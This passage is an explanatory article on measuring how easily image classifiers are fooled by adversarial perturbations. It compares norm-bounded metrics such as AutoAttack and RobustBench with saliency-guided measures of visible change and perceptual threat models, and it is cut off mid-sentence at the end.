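# Measuring how easily an image classifier is fooled: saliency-guided perturbations and visible change

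## Two ways to ask how easily a classifier is fooled

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the ten digits or the thousand object categories of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs used as a standard test. Most classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. They can be very accurate on ordinary photographs and still mislabel one after a slight change that would not affect how a person labels it. A classifier's robustness is how well it withstands such changes.

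Researchers usually report robustness by choosing a mathematical measure of distance between images, setting a limit, and counting how many images the classifier still gets right when every alteration stays within that limit. A less common approach is to change the pixels on which the classifier's output depends most, stop when it has moved from one confident answer to another, and record how much the picture has visibly changed. There is no agreed metric of this kind, so an evaluator has to combine research on how to explain classifiers, how to attack them, and how people judge image quality.

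### From pixels to confidence

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the usual convention: a grey-scale image has one intensity per pixel, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. A handwritten digit of 28 × 28 pixels is therefore a list of 784 numbers. The network passes the list through successive layers of arithmetic and ends with one raw score for each class, the logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and means little alone. The softmax function converts the logits z into confidences p:

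p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Here c is a class and the sum runs over all classes. The confidences lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the class with the highest confidence is the prediction. If the logits for cat, dog and fox are 5, 2 and 1, the confidences are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Only the gaps between logits matter, so adding 10 to all three would not change the confidences. A high confidence doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, because the softmax function gives a high confidence to any class whose logit is far above the others, even if it is the wrong class.

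### Adversarial examples

Carlini and Wagner credit Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing that a small change to an image can change its predicted class. If x is the original image and δ the change, or perturbation, the altered image is x′ = x + δ. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, give two conditions for calling x′ an adversarial example: the classifier labels it differently from x, and it is "visually similar" to x. Anyone can check the label by running the classifier, but visual similarity is much harder to define, because a rigorous definition would need a formal account of human perception.

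A workable version of the similarity condition is that a person would still give the altered image its original label. The change can be visible. For example, a handwritten 7 with white speckles around it is clearly altered, but a person would still read it as a 7. The changes in adversarial examples can therefore range from undetectable to immediately obvious, which is why visible change is worth measuring.

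An attack can be targeted, meaning that it aims at one chosen wrong class, or untargeted, meaning that any wrong class will do.

### Gradients and saliency maps

To fool a classifier with few changes, it helps to know which pixels matter. The gradient supplies a first estimate. It is a list with one entry for each input number, and each entry is the rate at which a class's score changes as that number changes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, explain it by starting from a much simpler classifier, whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels:

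S(x) = w·x + b

In that case the size of each weight in w is the importance of the matching pixel. Near any particular image x₀, a weighted sum approximates a deep network's score, and the weights of that sum are the gradient of S at x₀. The larger the magnitude of a pixel's entry in the gradient, the more a small change to that pixel moves the score. Brightening the pixel raises the score if the entry is positive and lowers it if the entry is negative.

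Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) give a small example in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. They trained a tiny network with two inputs to compute the logical AND, so its output should be near 1 only when both inputs round to 1. With inputs of 1 and 0.37, the output was 0.11. With inputs of 1 and 0.43, it was 0.95, although 0.43 still rounds to 0 and the output should have stayed near 0. The gradient with respect to the second input is very steep between those two points and almost flat when either input is near 0, so it shows where a small change will have a large effect. But the gradient is strictly local, so computing it in the flat region would give little indication of the steep one.

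A saliency map is the gradient, or some refinement of it, shown as a picture. Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of each entry and, for colour images, keep the largest of the three values at each pixel. Computing this map takes one backward pass through the network. Bright areas often fall on the predicted object, though *SmoothGrad* (2017), a paper on cleaning up such maps, calls the match with regions a human would pick out "rough at best". The map describes the classifier, so its bright areas may not be the parts of the image that people use to recognise the object.

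### The size of a perturbation

A norm reduces a perturbation to a single number. Four norms are common, and each treats the changes δ₁, δ₂, … differently. We can compare them using two perturbations of a dark 28 × 28 grey-scale image, a speck that turns one black pixel white and a haze that brightens all 784 pixels by 0.05.

| Norm | In words | In symbols | Speck | Haze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of pixels changed | count of i with δᵢ ≠ 0 | 1 | 784 |
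| L1 | total change | Σ \|δᵢ\| | 1 | 39.2 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | √(Σ δᵢ²) | 1 | 1.4 |
| L∞ | largest single change | max \|δᵢ\| | 1 | 0.05 |

The speck is the smaller perturbation in L0, L1 and L2, but it is twenty times larger in L∞. (For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once in L0 if any of its three values differs.) These norms don't show which of the two perturbations a person would notice first. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016), a paper on training networks that also tests their robustness, states that the ideal measure would correspond to how easily a human observer notices the perturbation, and that researchers compute norms in its place.

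### Two questions

The usual question about robustness is how large a perturbation must be, in a chosen norm, before the classifier errs. For an image x with true label y, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, look for the δ with the smallest p-norm, ‖δ‖_p, such that the classifier's prediction on x + δ differs from y and every pixel of x + δ stays between 0 and 1. Benchmarks more often fix a budget ε and report robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under every perturbation of size at most ε. Minimum perturbation size and robust accuracy are both norm-bounded metrics.

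The other question is how much the image must visibly change before a confident prediction flips. Here, some measure of what a person would notice replaces the norm, and the classifier counts as fooled only if it starts out confident in one class and ends up confident in another. Hu, Meng and colleagues (2026) give an example in *DDSA*. A classifier correctly labelled a photograph of a train with 96.81% confidence, but after they altered pixels that a saliency map had marked as influential, it labelled the photograph a person with 97.06% confidence.

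Requiring high confidence keeps borderline images from dominating the result. With only two classes, a confidence of 51% means the logits differ by 0.04, so almost any disturbance could reverse the prediction, and the flip may show only that the image was ambiguous. A confidence of 95% means a difference of 2.9, so reaching 95% in the opposite class takes a swing of 5.9, which is much harder to attribute to ambiguity.

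The answers to the two questions can differ widely. Suppose a greyscale photograph, 224 pixels high, shows a black doorway beside a white wall, with one sharp vertical edge between them. If the camera turns very slightly, so that everything in the frame moves sideways by one pixel, people see the same picture. But 224 pixels change from one extreme to the other, so the shift has an L∞ size of 1, the largest possible. In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) demonstrates one attack with an L∞ limit of 8/255, or about 0.03. The shift is about thirty times that size, so a norm-bounded test with the same limit would never include it.

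Such shifts sometimes fool classifiers. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) imitated the turning camera by cutting a 224 × 224 window out of a slightly larger photograph and moving the window by one pixel, so that one column of the scene left the frame and another entered. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a one-pixel shift in a random direction changed the predicted class 5.5% of the time for ResNet-50, a widely used older network, and 2.4% of the time for DINOv2, a much larger model from 2023. When an adversary could choose the direction, the prediction changed for about 14% of photographs with ResNet-50 and 7% with DINOv2. For those photographs, an almost invisible change is enough to alter the prediction, yet the same change can be very large in L∞. Shifman and Weiss counted every change of label, whatever the classifier's confidence, so some of these cases would not qualify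 as confident flips, but this doesn't affect the gap between visible change and change in L∞.

Engstrom and colleagues note that two images look alike if they are close enough in a norm, which is why the convention took hold. They add that two images can also look alike when they are far apart in that norm.

### The steps of the measurement

An evaluator who wants to measure visible change has seven things to do.

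1. Choose images that the classifier labels correctly and with high confidence. An image that it already gets wrong would count as fooled after no change at all.
2. Compute a saliency map for each image, to rank its pixels by their influence on the classifier's output.
3. Change the pixels in the order of the map, starting with the most influential. The map fixes the place of each change, and the evaluator must still decide on its direction and strength.
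4. Stop at a confident flip, when some other class passes a confidence stated in advance. Any threshold of 50% or more guarantees that the new class is also the top one.
5. Score the visible change between the original image and the altered one. The direct way is to ask people. The cheaper way is to compute a perceptual distance, an estimate of how different two images look. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, lists several, among them SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure, and LPIPS, which compares the responses of a neural network to the two images.
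6. Summarise the scores over many images, and report how many images never flipped. Leaving those out would make a sturdy classifier look weaker than it is.
7. Check that the result describes the classifier and is not a by-product of the way the pixels were chosen and changed.

The last step is necessary because the procedure follows a single path through the possible perturbations. Other changes might have flipped the prediction while disturbing the picture less, so the score is at best an upper bound on the visible change needed to flip it. Norm-bounded metrics have the same weakness in practice. Scionis and colleagues point out that searching for the smallest perturbation also gives only an upper bound, and that high robust accuracy may come from a strong defence or from a weak attack.

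### Where the method comes from

Saliency maps were first used to inspect classifiers. Papernot and colleagues then used them to choose which pixels to alter in an attack now known as JSMA, which changes the most salient pixels two at a time until the classifier outputs a chosen wrong class. They reported how much change was needed to fool the network as the percentage of pixels altered. This is an L0 measure, so saliency-guided perturbation did not yet include a score for how visible the changes were.

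Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Visible Progress on Adversarial Images and a New Saliency Map*, tested a defence that trains the network on images in a different colour format. They judged it by how visible the changes needed to fool the network became. They searched for each fooling image by ordinary gradient descent over the whole image, stopping as soon as the network's confidence passed 50%. They used the saliency map only in a separate section on interpretability, to help explain why a network mislabelled a picture.

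These two papers have not led to a standard metric. Saliency still guides attacks. In *Don't Waste the Noise*, Shirian and Vadaei (2026) use a gradient map to steer a perturbation towards influential pixels, but they score the attack by how often it succeeds within a fixed L1 budget. Hu and colleagues report success rates and the share of the image they altered, but they did not test what viewers notice.

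There is also no settled way to measure visibility. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine separate indices of image quality because individual indices can give conflicting results for adversarial images. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) argue in *SCOOTER* that automated metrics predict human perception poorly, and they recruited 346 people to judge images instead. They tested six attacks designed to work without a norm limit, and all six produced images that failed their test of imperceptibility. Evaluators therefore have to choose a saliency map, a confidence threshold and a measure of visibility, and report all three, because scores obtained under different choices are not comparable.

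## What norm-bounded metrics measure, and the case for measuring visible change

Robust accuracy can be calculated from minimum perturbation sizes. Write d(x) for the smallest ‖δ‖_p that makes the classifier err on an image x, with d(x) = 0 if it already gets x wrong. An image survives a budget ε when its distance is larger than ε, so robust accuracy over n images is

ρ(ε) = (number of images with d(x) > ε) / n

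Plotting ρ against ε gives what Scionis and colleagues call the robustness–perturbation curve. At ε = 0 the curve equals the classifier's ordinary accuracy, and it never rises as the budget ε grows. Robust accuracy at a stated budget is one point on this curve.

Suppose five images have L∞ distances of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. Ordinary accuracy is 80%, because the classifier gets the first image wrong even when it is unperturbed. At a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, the classifier still gets two images right, so robust accuracy is 40%. It falls to 20% at 0.05 and to zero at 0.06. The average distance is 0.026, and so is the area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget. The two are always equal, because each image adds a strip of height 1/n and width d(x) to the area.

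For most large networks, evaluators can only estimate d(x) by attacking them. An attack gives an upper bound on d(x), so the measured curve lies on or above the true one.

Even the true curve would not show how rare working perturbations are, because an image counts as lost at a budget if a single perturbation within it works. In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2022) propose a supplementary measure, adversarial sparsity, of how hard it is to find a working perturbation when the search is restricted to certain directions. They used it to detect gains that robust accuracy did not show, including some from data augmentation (training on modified copies of the images).

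### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A weak attack makes any classifier look hard to fool, so most researchers report results against the same strong attack, AutoAttack. Croce and Hein published it in 2020 as a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the evaluator to tune. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail.

Two of the four are versions of projected gradient descent. This method starts from a random perturbation within the budget and computes the gradient of a loss L, a number that rises as the classifier does worse on the true label. It then moves every pixel a small step α in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has changed by more than the budget allows. For L∞, one step is

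δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε)

The two versions in AutoAttack adjust the step size as they go and differ in the loss. One uses cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the confidence in the true class. When a classifier is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss is almost zero and the attack can stall, so a classifier with inflated logits may seem robust when it is not. The other version uses a ratio of differences between logits, which stays the same when every logit is multiplied by the same factor. The third attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary, searches for the smallest perturbation that works. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients. It alters randomly placed square patches and keeps the alterations that bring the classifier closer to an error.

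RobustBench is a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack at fixed budgets. The budget is 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. It is 8/255 in L∞ for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet. The maintainers also welcome adaptive attacks, which researchers design against one defence, and list the lowest accuracy any evaluation has found as the "best known" figure.

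Adaptive attacks change which networks rank first on RobustBench. On CIFAR-10 in L∞, the leader is a network from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. It labels 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under attack. They trained it adversarially, on images altered by projected gradient descent. A later method, MeanSparse, suppresses small variations in the same network's internal features. That raised the AutoAttack score to 75.28%, but an adaptive attack that worked around the suppression lowered it to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, a network with 42.66% also ranks first because an adaptive attack cut the MeanSparse version from 44.78% to 42.25%.

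For the other two tests, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives leading AutoAttack scores of 87.28% on CIFAR-10 in L2 and 62.12% on ImageNet. Both belong to MeanSparse networks, so they may also be a few points too high. Bunzel found in July 2026 that the newest model in the table dated from 2024, and in June *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the network of Bartoldson and colleagues in first place on CIFAR-10. In September, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reported 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at the usual L∞ budget. That classifier has random elements, which RobustBench does not allow, and its evaluators used a variant of AutoAttack that averages over repeated random runs, so its score does not belong in the same ranking.

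### Why one budget is not enough

A leaderboard of this kind shows only one point on each classifier's curve, at a single ε. To examine what that leaves out, Scionis and colleagues tested 20 defended classifiers for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. They ran attacks that search for the smallest perturbation in each of the four norms, which gives the whole curve.

Scionis and colleagues judged their attacks with a method from an earlier benchmark, AttackBench. It runs a pool of attacks on one classifier and keeps the smallest perturbation found for each image. The curve of these minima is the attack frontier, and an attack's Attack Optimality Index, between 0 and 1, measures how close its own curve comes to that frontier. Scionis and colleagues combined several attacks and allowed them 12,000 passes through the network per image. Of the 13 classifiers they held out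 for testing, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack's index on 12 in L2 and on 10 in L∞. At the single standard L∞ budget, however, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average. The frontier also depends on the pool, which contained only gradient-based attacks, so a defence that disrupts gradients could look better than it is.

They then used AutoAttack to rank the classifiers at ten budgets. In L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places across the range. In L∞, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two. Some movement is unsurprising, because the ranking at very small budgets is close to a ranking by ordinary accuracy. In L∞, they found only one pair that swapped places solely above the standard budget. But the reversals can be large. At the standard L2 budget of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 classifier led another by 71.1% to 58.9%, yet the second was slightly ahead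 over the whole curve.

They score the whole curve with the Defense Optimality Index. For each image, they take the largest distance that any classifier in the group achieved, and they call the curve of these distances the defense frontier. A classifier's index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier. Suppose classifier A has distances of 0.03 and 0.04 on two images, and classifier B has 0.01 and 0.08. At a budget of 0.02, A scores 100% and B scores 50%. At 0.05, A scores zero and B still scores 50%. The frontier takes 0.03 from A and 0.08 from B, for an average of 0.055. Since the area under a curve equals the average distance, A's index is 0.035/0.055, or 64%, and B's is 0.045/0.055, or 82%.

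So B ranks above A, although one of its two images fails at a third of the size that A withstands. The frontier's area is the same for every classifier in the group, so the index ranks them by average distance, and one very sturdy image can make up for a fragile one. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area alone can't show whether a classifier is strong against small perturbations or large ones, and they advise looking at the part of the curve that matters for the intended use.

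The choice of norm matters even more than the choice of budget. The table gives the ranks, out of 20, of four of their CIFAR-10 classifiers on the Defense Optimality Index, each adversarially trained in a different norm.

| Norm used in training | Place in L0 | Place in L1 | Place in L2 | Place in L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| L1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| L2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
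| L∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |

Each of the four ranks first under the norm it was trained on. The one trained on L0 is the best of the 20 when an attacker may change only a few pixels, but its robust accuracy is 0.0% at the standard L∞ budget. A claim that a classifier is robust therefore means little unless the norm is specified, and the choice of norm needs some other justification. None of the four norms is a good choice if the aim is to measure what a person would notice.

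### Two perturbations of equal length

Take a white handwritten digit on a black background, 28 × 28 pixels in size. One perturbation turns 32 of the black pixels white, a change of 1.0 in each. The other changes all 784 pixels by 0.2, so that the black background becomes dark grey and the white strokes become slightly dimmer. Their L2 sizes are

√(32 × 1.0²) = 5.66 and √(784 × 0.2²) = 5.6

which differ by about 1%. The pictures look nothing alike. The first has stark white marks on a clean background, and the second is the same digit with less contrast, as if photographed through mist.

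Other norms give them different sizes but, as with the speck and the haze, rank them in opposite orders. The white marks are five times as large as the mist in L∞, while the mist is almost five times as large as the marks in L1.

Reporting all four norms together does not help either. The 32 white pixels could form a small block in an empty corner, or a bar at the top of a handwritten 1 that turns it into a 7. Both changes have an L0 and L1 size of 32, an L2 size of 5.66 and an L∞ size of 1. In the second case a person would also change the label to 7, so a classifier that outputs "7" is correct.

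### The argument for measuring visible change

Researchers adopted small norms as a stand-in for changes that a person would not notice, and papers still describe them that way. Bartoldson and colleagues, for example, introduce the CIFAR-10 problem as one of robustness to "imperceptible perturbations", although the test checks only that no pixel value changes by more than 8/255. If the norm is a stand-in, a measure that follows human perception more closely would serve the purpose better. But an imperfect stand-in can still be good enough, so the case for measuring visible change depends largely on how poorly the norm tracks what people notice.

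Bartoldson and colleagues found that a change of 8/255, the most popular budget, is not always negligible on a 32 × 32 photograph. In a small study, they showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network. They estimate that roughly 10% of AutoAttack's images no longer fit their original labels, and that human accuracy on such data is therefore about 90%. One picture of a horse, for example, had changed enough for people to disagree that it showed a horse. Their projections of classifier accuracy also level off near 90% as networks and training sets grow. On this estimate, a classifier could get a perfect score on the leaderboard only by giving some images labels that people would no longer give them. The images came from attacks on a robust network, however, which tend to mislead people more than attacks on ordinary networks do.

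The next premise, that norms take no account of where a change falls or what lies behind it, follows from the formulas. Shuffling the entries of δ leaves every norm the same, so a compact block and a scatter of specks have the same size. Reversing the sign of some entries has no effect either. On a plain mid-grey image, brightening every pixel by 0.2 gives a lighter plain grey, while brightening and darkening alternate pixels by 0.2 gives a checkerboard, yet the two changes have the same size in every norm. Since x does not appear in ‖δ‖, a dark speck is the same size on a clear sky as it is on gravel, where a viewer might never find it. Experiments with human observers confirm that norms fit human vision poorly.

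*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) compares four perturbations of a photograph of a rose hip, each with an L∞ size of 240/255, close to the largest possible. After random noise, motion blur or a change in colour saturation, the picture still showed a rose hip. The fourth perturbation turned it into a picture of a different class. Any L∞ budget large enough to include the three harmless changes therefore includes the fourth, and a classifier that still answered "rose hip" for all four would be wrong about the fourth. A smaller budget excludes all four, including the three that a good classifier should withstand.

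The last premise is that a high-confidence error does more harm than a low-confidence one. This is true if the system's actions depend on its confidence. If software handles every image above 90% confidence by itself and sends the rest to a person, that person can correct a wrong answer at 55% but never sees one at 97%. In a system that always takes the top class, though, the two errors have the same consequences.

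Confidence is also easy to manipulate. In the earlier example with logits of 5, 2 and 1, the top class had a confidence of 93.6%. Halving every logit lowers this to 73.6% without changing the prediction on any image. Two classifiers that make the same prediction on every image could therefore differ in how often they produce a confident flip, only because their logits are scaled differently.

This premise also supports less than the other two. It is a reason to require a confident flip before counting the classifier as fooled, but an evaluator could do that and still report the perturbation in L2. Carlini and Wagner's attack already has a setting for requiring a wider gap between the logits. The case for replacing the norm itself has to rest on its mismatch with human perception.

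### What norms do better

A norm has the advantage of being exact. Anyone who computes the L2 size of the 32 white pixels gets 5.66, without recruiting viewers or agreeing on a screen and a viewing distance. Researchers can compare results from different laboratories in one table, and they can use a later attack to correct an earlier figure, as happened with MeanSparse.

Norms also make the search for perturbations tractable. When a perturbation exceeds the budget, the nearest one within the budget is very easy to compute. In L∞ the attacker clips each pixel's change to the limit. In L2 the attacker scales down the whole perturbation, for example multiplying one of size 5.6 by 0.089 to fit a budget of 0.5. Attacks repeat this step many times for each image, which would be slow if each step required solving a difficult problem or asking a person. Perceptual distances computed by neural networks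 are also vulnerable to adversarial attack themselves, as Muthukumar and colleagues point out. An attacker who optimises against one may find an image that scores as nearly unchanged but looks plainly different to people.

The greatest advantage of norm bounds may be that they allow proofs of robustness. Suppose the true class's lead over a rival is a weighted sum of the pixels. If no pixel can change by more than ε, the lead can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With two pixels, weights of 2 and −1, and a budget of 0.1, that is 0.3, so a lead of more than 0.3 is safe against every perturbation in the budget, including those that no attack has tried. Such bounds can be carried through the layers of a deep network, though they get looser along the way. One small network on RobustBench has a proved robust accuracy of 32.24% and scores 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its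 true robust accuracy lies between the two. Getting bounds this close greatly reduced the network's accuracy on unaltered images, which is only 44.73%. A saliency-guided search cannot give such a guarantee because it yields only an upper bound.

A second reply is that a classifier fooled inside a tiny norm ball (the set of all perturbations within a small budget) has failed, whatever people see. If no pixel value changes by more than 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, the photograph is unchanged for every practical purpose, and a classifier that changes its answer is wrong. The undefended network at the bottom of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered images and 0.0% of attacked ones. Knowing more about human perception would hardly make that result less troubling.

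This reply seems correct for tiny budgets but weakens as the budget grows. The 10% of spoiled labels suggests that 8/255 is already too large for the argument to cover every CIFAR-10 image. Surviving every small perturbation also does not show how a classifier handles large pixel changes that people overlook, such as those caused by a slight turn of the camera. The reply is still a reason not to rely on visible change alone. A search that alters the most salient pixels one at a time could need conspicuous marks to fool a classifier that an invisible change across the whole image would have fooled. The evaluator would then wrongly report that the classifier is robust, and a norm-bounded attack would reveal the mistake.

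The remaining objection to both kinds of metric is that real attackers often don't need to hide their changes. Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past an automatic filter may be happy to add a thick border or bright dots, as long as the recipients can still make out the content. Nobody compares the altered picture with the original, and perhaps nobody looks at it at all before it passes the filter. A classifier that is fooled only by conspicuous changes offers no protection in this case. Visible change matters most where a person sees the same images as the classifier and could step in, for example when staff review the inputs to an automated check. Elsewhere, attackers are limited by cost, access, or the need to keep the content recognisable, and neither a small norm nor low visibility describes those limits well.

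### A threat model that depends on the image

Muthukumar and colleagues propose a measure called Projected Displacement, which addresses the requirement that the content stay recognisable and keeps much of the convenience of a norm. They define a threat model as a way of scoring perturbations together with a limit on the score, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 is one example. Their score depends on a perturbation's direction and the image it is added to, as well as its size, which is all that a norm-based threat model takes into account.

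They call a direction unsafe if moving far enough along it turns the image into one with a different true label. Write u for an unsafe direction, as a vector of length 1, and g(x, u) for the distance one can travel from x along u before the true label changes. The threat of a perturbation is

threat(x, δ) = the largest value, over all unsafe u, of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u)

Here ⟨δ, u⟩ is the length of the part of δ that points along u. The fraction is therefore the share of the distance to another class that the perturbation covers. Perturbations that point away from every other class score zero.

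Two perturbations of a two-pixel image can be equal in L0, L1, L2 and L∞ but differ in threat. Suppose the image has one unsafe direction, which lies along the first pixel, and the true label changes at a distance of 0.5. A perturbation of (0.4, 0.1) then has a threat of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, while (0.1, 0.4) has a threat of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

The unsafe directions for real photographs are unknown, so Muthukumar and colleagues estimate them from the training data. For a picture of a rose hip, they use the directions from that picture to each training image of another class. Unlike DreamSim, a perceptual distance they use for comparison, this method doesn't require a neural network trained on human judgments. Evaluators can also add knowledge of the task, such as which classes are closely related or which region of the picture contains the object.

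The measure stays computable because the perturbations it permits form a convex region. Keeping the threat below a limit ε means keeping ⟨δ, u⟩ below ε · g(x, u) for every unsafe direction u. Each of these conditions sets a flat boundary in the space of perturbations, so the straight line between any two permitted perturbations contains only permitted ones. An attack can therefore replace a perturbation that exceeds the limit with the nearest permitted one, just as it does with a norm. Muthukumar and colleagues adapted AutoAttack in this way and ran it on robust classifiers from RobustBench. On ImageNet, they report that a low limit on the threat permits noise, blur and compression with very large norms but excludes perturbations that change the true label. They also report that the measure is competitive with DreamSim at telling the two kinds apart.

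Projected Displacement thus accounts for the image and the direction of the change, which norms ignore, and can still be optimised. But it measures how close a picture has come to belonging to another class, not how noticeable the change is. Heavy motion blur can have a low threat because the rose hip is still a rose hip, although anyone would see the blur at a glance. The estimate also depends on the available training images, since it leaves out any unsafe direction that none of them represents. The distance to another true class may be more useful for testing whether a filter can be evaded, but judging whether a human reviewer would spot the alteration requires a separate measure of visibility.

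## Computing a saliency map to guide the perturbation

For a linear classifier, a saliency map is an exact guide to which pixels to change. Take an image of four pixels with values (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and a classifier that chooses between two classes. Suppose the lead of the predicted class, meaning its logit minus the other class's logit, is

lead(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 1.5

The lead, or margin, for this image is 3, and the prediction flips once the lead drops below zero. The saliency map is the list of weights, (3, 1, 1, 1). Darkening the first pixel by 0.1 lowers the lead by 0.3, whatever the other pixels are, and darkening any other pixel by 0.1 lowers it by 0.1.

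The cheapest way to bring the lead down to zero depends on how we measure the cost.

| Measure | Changes to the four pixels | Calculation | Least change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | −0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | 3 / √(3² + 1² + 1² + 1²) | 0.866 |
| L∞ | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 3 / (3 + 1 + 1 + 1) | 0.5 |
| First pixel alone | −1, 0, 0, 0 | 3 / 3 | 1.0 |

All three solutions come from the same map. The L2 solution changes each pixel in proportion to its weight, the L∞ solution uses only the signs of the weights, and the one-pixel solution uses only the largest weight. An evaluator who ignored the map and turned the last three pixels black would remove only half the lead, which is not enough to change the prediction.

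The more pixels an image has, the less a small change to every pixel looks like a large change to a few. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that moving every pixel by a small amount a, in the direction of its weight's sign, changes a linear score by a·m·n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of pixels. For a 28 × 28 image with weights of size 0.1, changing every pixel by 0.038 is enough to overcome a lead of 3. If each changed pixel instead moves from one extreme to the other, 30 pixels are enough. The map can therefore guide either a faint change across the whole image or a stark change to a few pixels, and the evaluator has to choose between them.

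Two complications arise even in the linear case. First, a pixel can only move as far as black or white allows. If the first pixel had started at 0.1, blackening it would have lowered the score by only 0.3, so the best ranking multiplies each pixel's weight by how far the pixel can still move. Second, changing the classification with high confidence requires moving the score well past the decision boundary. This image starts at 95% confidence, and reaching 95% in the other class would mean darkening the first pixel by almost 2, which is impossible. Even an entirely black image would give the other class a confidence of only 82%.

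### From weights to gradients

Many deep networks consist largely of ReLUs, units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, each logit is exactly a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and the gradient gives the weights. Once a perturbation switches some ReLUs, the weights change. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) shows that the L2 calculation above is exact if no ReLU switches before the perturbation reaches the boundary, but notes that this condition typically fails in practice.

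A classifier with two pixels and one ReLU shows what can go wrong:

lead(x) = 3 · max(0, x₁ − 0.9) + x₂ − 0.5

If both pixels start at 1, the lead is 0.8 and the gradient is (3, 1). Based on the gradient, darkening the first pixel by 0.27 should be enough to eliminate the lead. But the ReLU switches off after a change of 0.1, when the lead is still 0.5, and darkening the first pixel further has no effect.

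An evaluator who relies on the original map would turn the first pixel black and then darken the second by 0.5, for a total change of 1.5. Recomputing the map after each small step would show that the first pixel stopped mattering once its value fell to 0.9, and the total change would be 0.6. Papernot and colleagues recompute their map after every change for this reason, which requires at least one more pass through the network each time. A map computed once takes less computation and gives a fixed order of pixels that other researchers can reproduce, but it may require far more change than necessary.

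The local approximation can still be good over short distances. Etmann and colleagues used it to estimate how far 1,000 images were from the decision boundary. The estimates correlated closely with the distances that Carlini and Wagner's attack found, both for a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and for one trained on ImageNet. But that attack searches for the smallest change in L2 and usually spreads it over many pixels. Turning a black pixel white changes that pixel much more, so the result only weakly supports relying on one map throughout a pixel-by-pixel attack.

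### Logits or probabilities

A saliency map can show the gradient of a logit or the gradient of a confidence. With two classes, the confidence p in the predicted class and its lead are related by

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) · ∂lead/∂xᵢ

The gradient of the confidence p includes the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a confidence of 50%, about 0.05 at 95% and 0.0001 at 99.99%. When the classifier is very sure, the confidence therefore hardly responds to any pixel, and this is where a search for a confident flip begins. The factor is the same for every pixel, so in principle it doesn't change their ranking. But at a logit lead of 20, single-precision arithmetic rounds the confidence to exactly 1, and the map can come out blank.

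With more than two classes, the gradient of a class's confidence also depends on the gradients of all the other logits. Simonyan and colleagues used logits to generate pictures typical of a class, because a class's confidence can rise merely because the other scores fall. When they tried confidences, the pictures were less distinct. Papernot and colleagues found that the softmax step produced extreme derivatives, which made their saliency maps less accurate, and got better results using the ten values just before it.

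Confidences have one advantage, because their gradients give almost no weight to very unlikely classes, whereas a map based on logits may include them. But an evaluator can rank pixels by logits and still use confidence to decide when to stop.

### Why a good explanation can be a poor guide

A saliency map of the predicted class's logit shows which pixels raise or lower that logit. But a flip depends on the gap between two logits, and the pixels that most affect one logit may not affect the gap. Suppose brightening pixel 1 raises the logits for cat and dog by 3 per unit each, perhaps because the pixel belongs to a patch of fur. The gap stays the same. If brightening pixel 2 raises the cat logit by 1 per unit and lowers the dog logit by 1, the gap changes by 2 per unit, even though pixel 2 has a smaller effect on the cat logit.

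The cat map correctly ranks pixel 1 first, since it influences the cat logit three times as much as pixel 2 does. But changing pixel 1 has no effect on the gap, while darkening pixel 2 narrows it by 2 per unit. The fur at pixel 1 therefore helps explain why the cat score is high, but changing it doesn't help an attacker.

The better guide for a flip is the gradient of the difference between the two logits. Etmann and colleagues use it to estimate the L2 distance from an image of predicted class c to the nearest other class:

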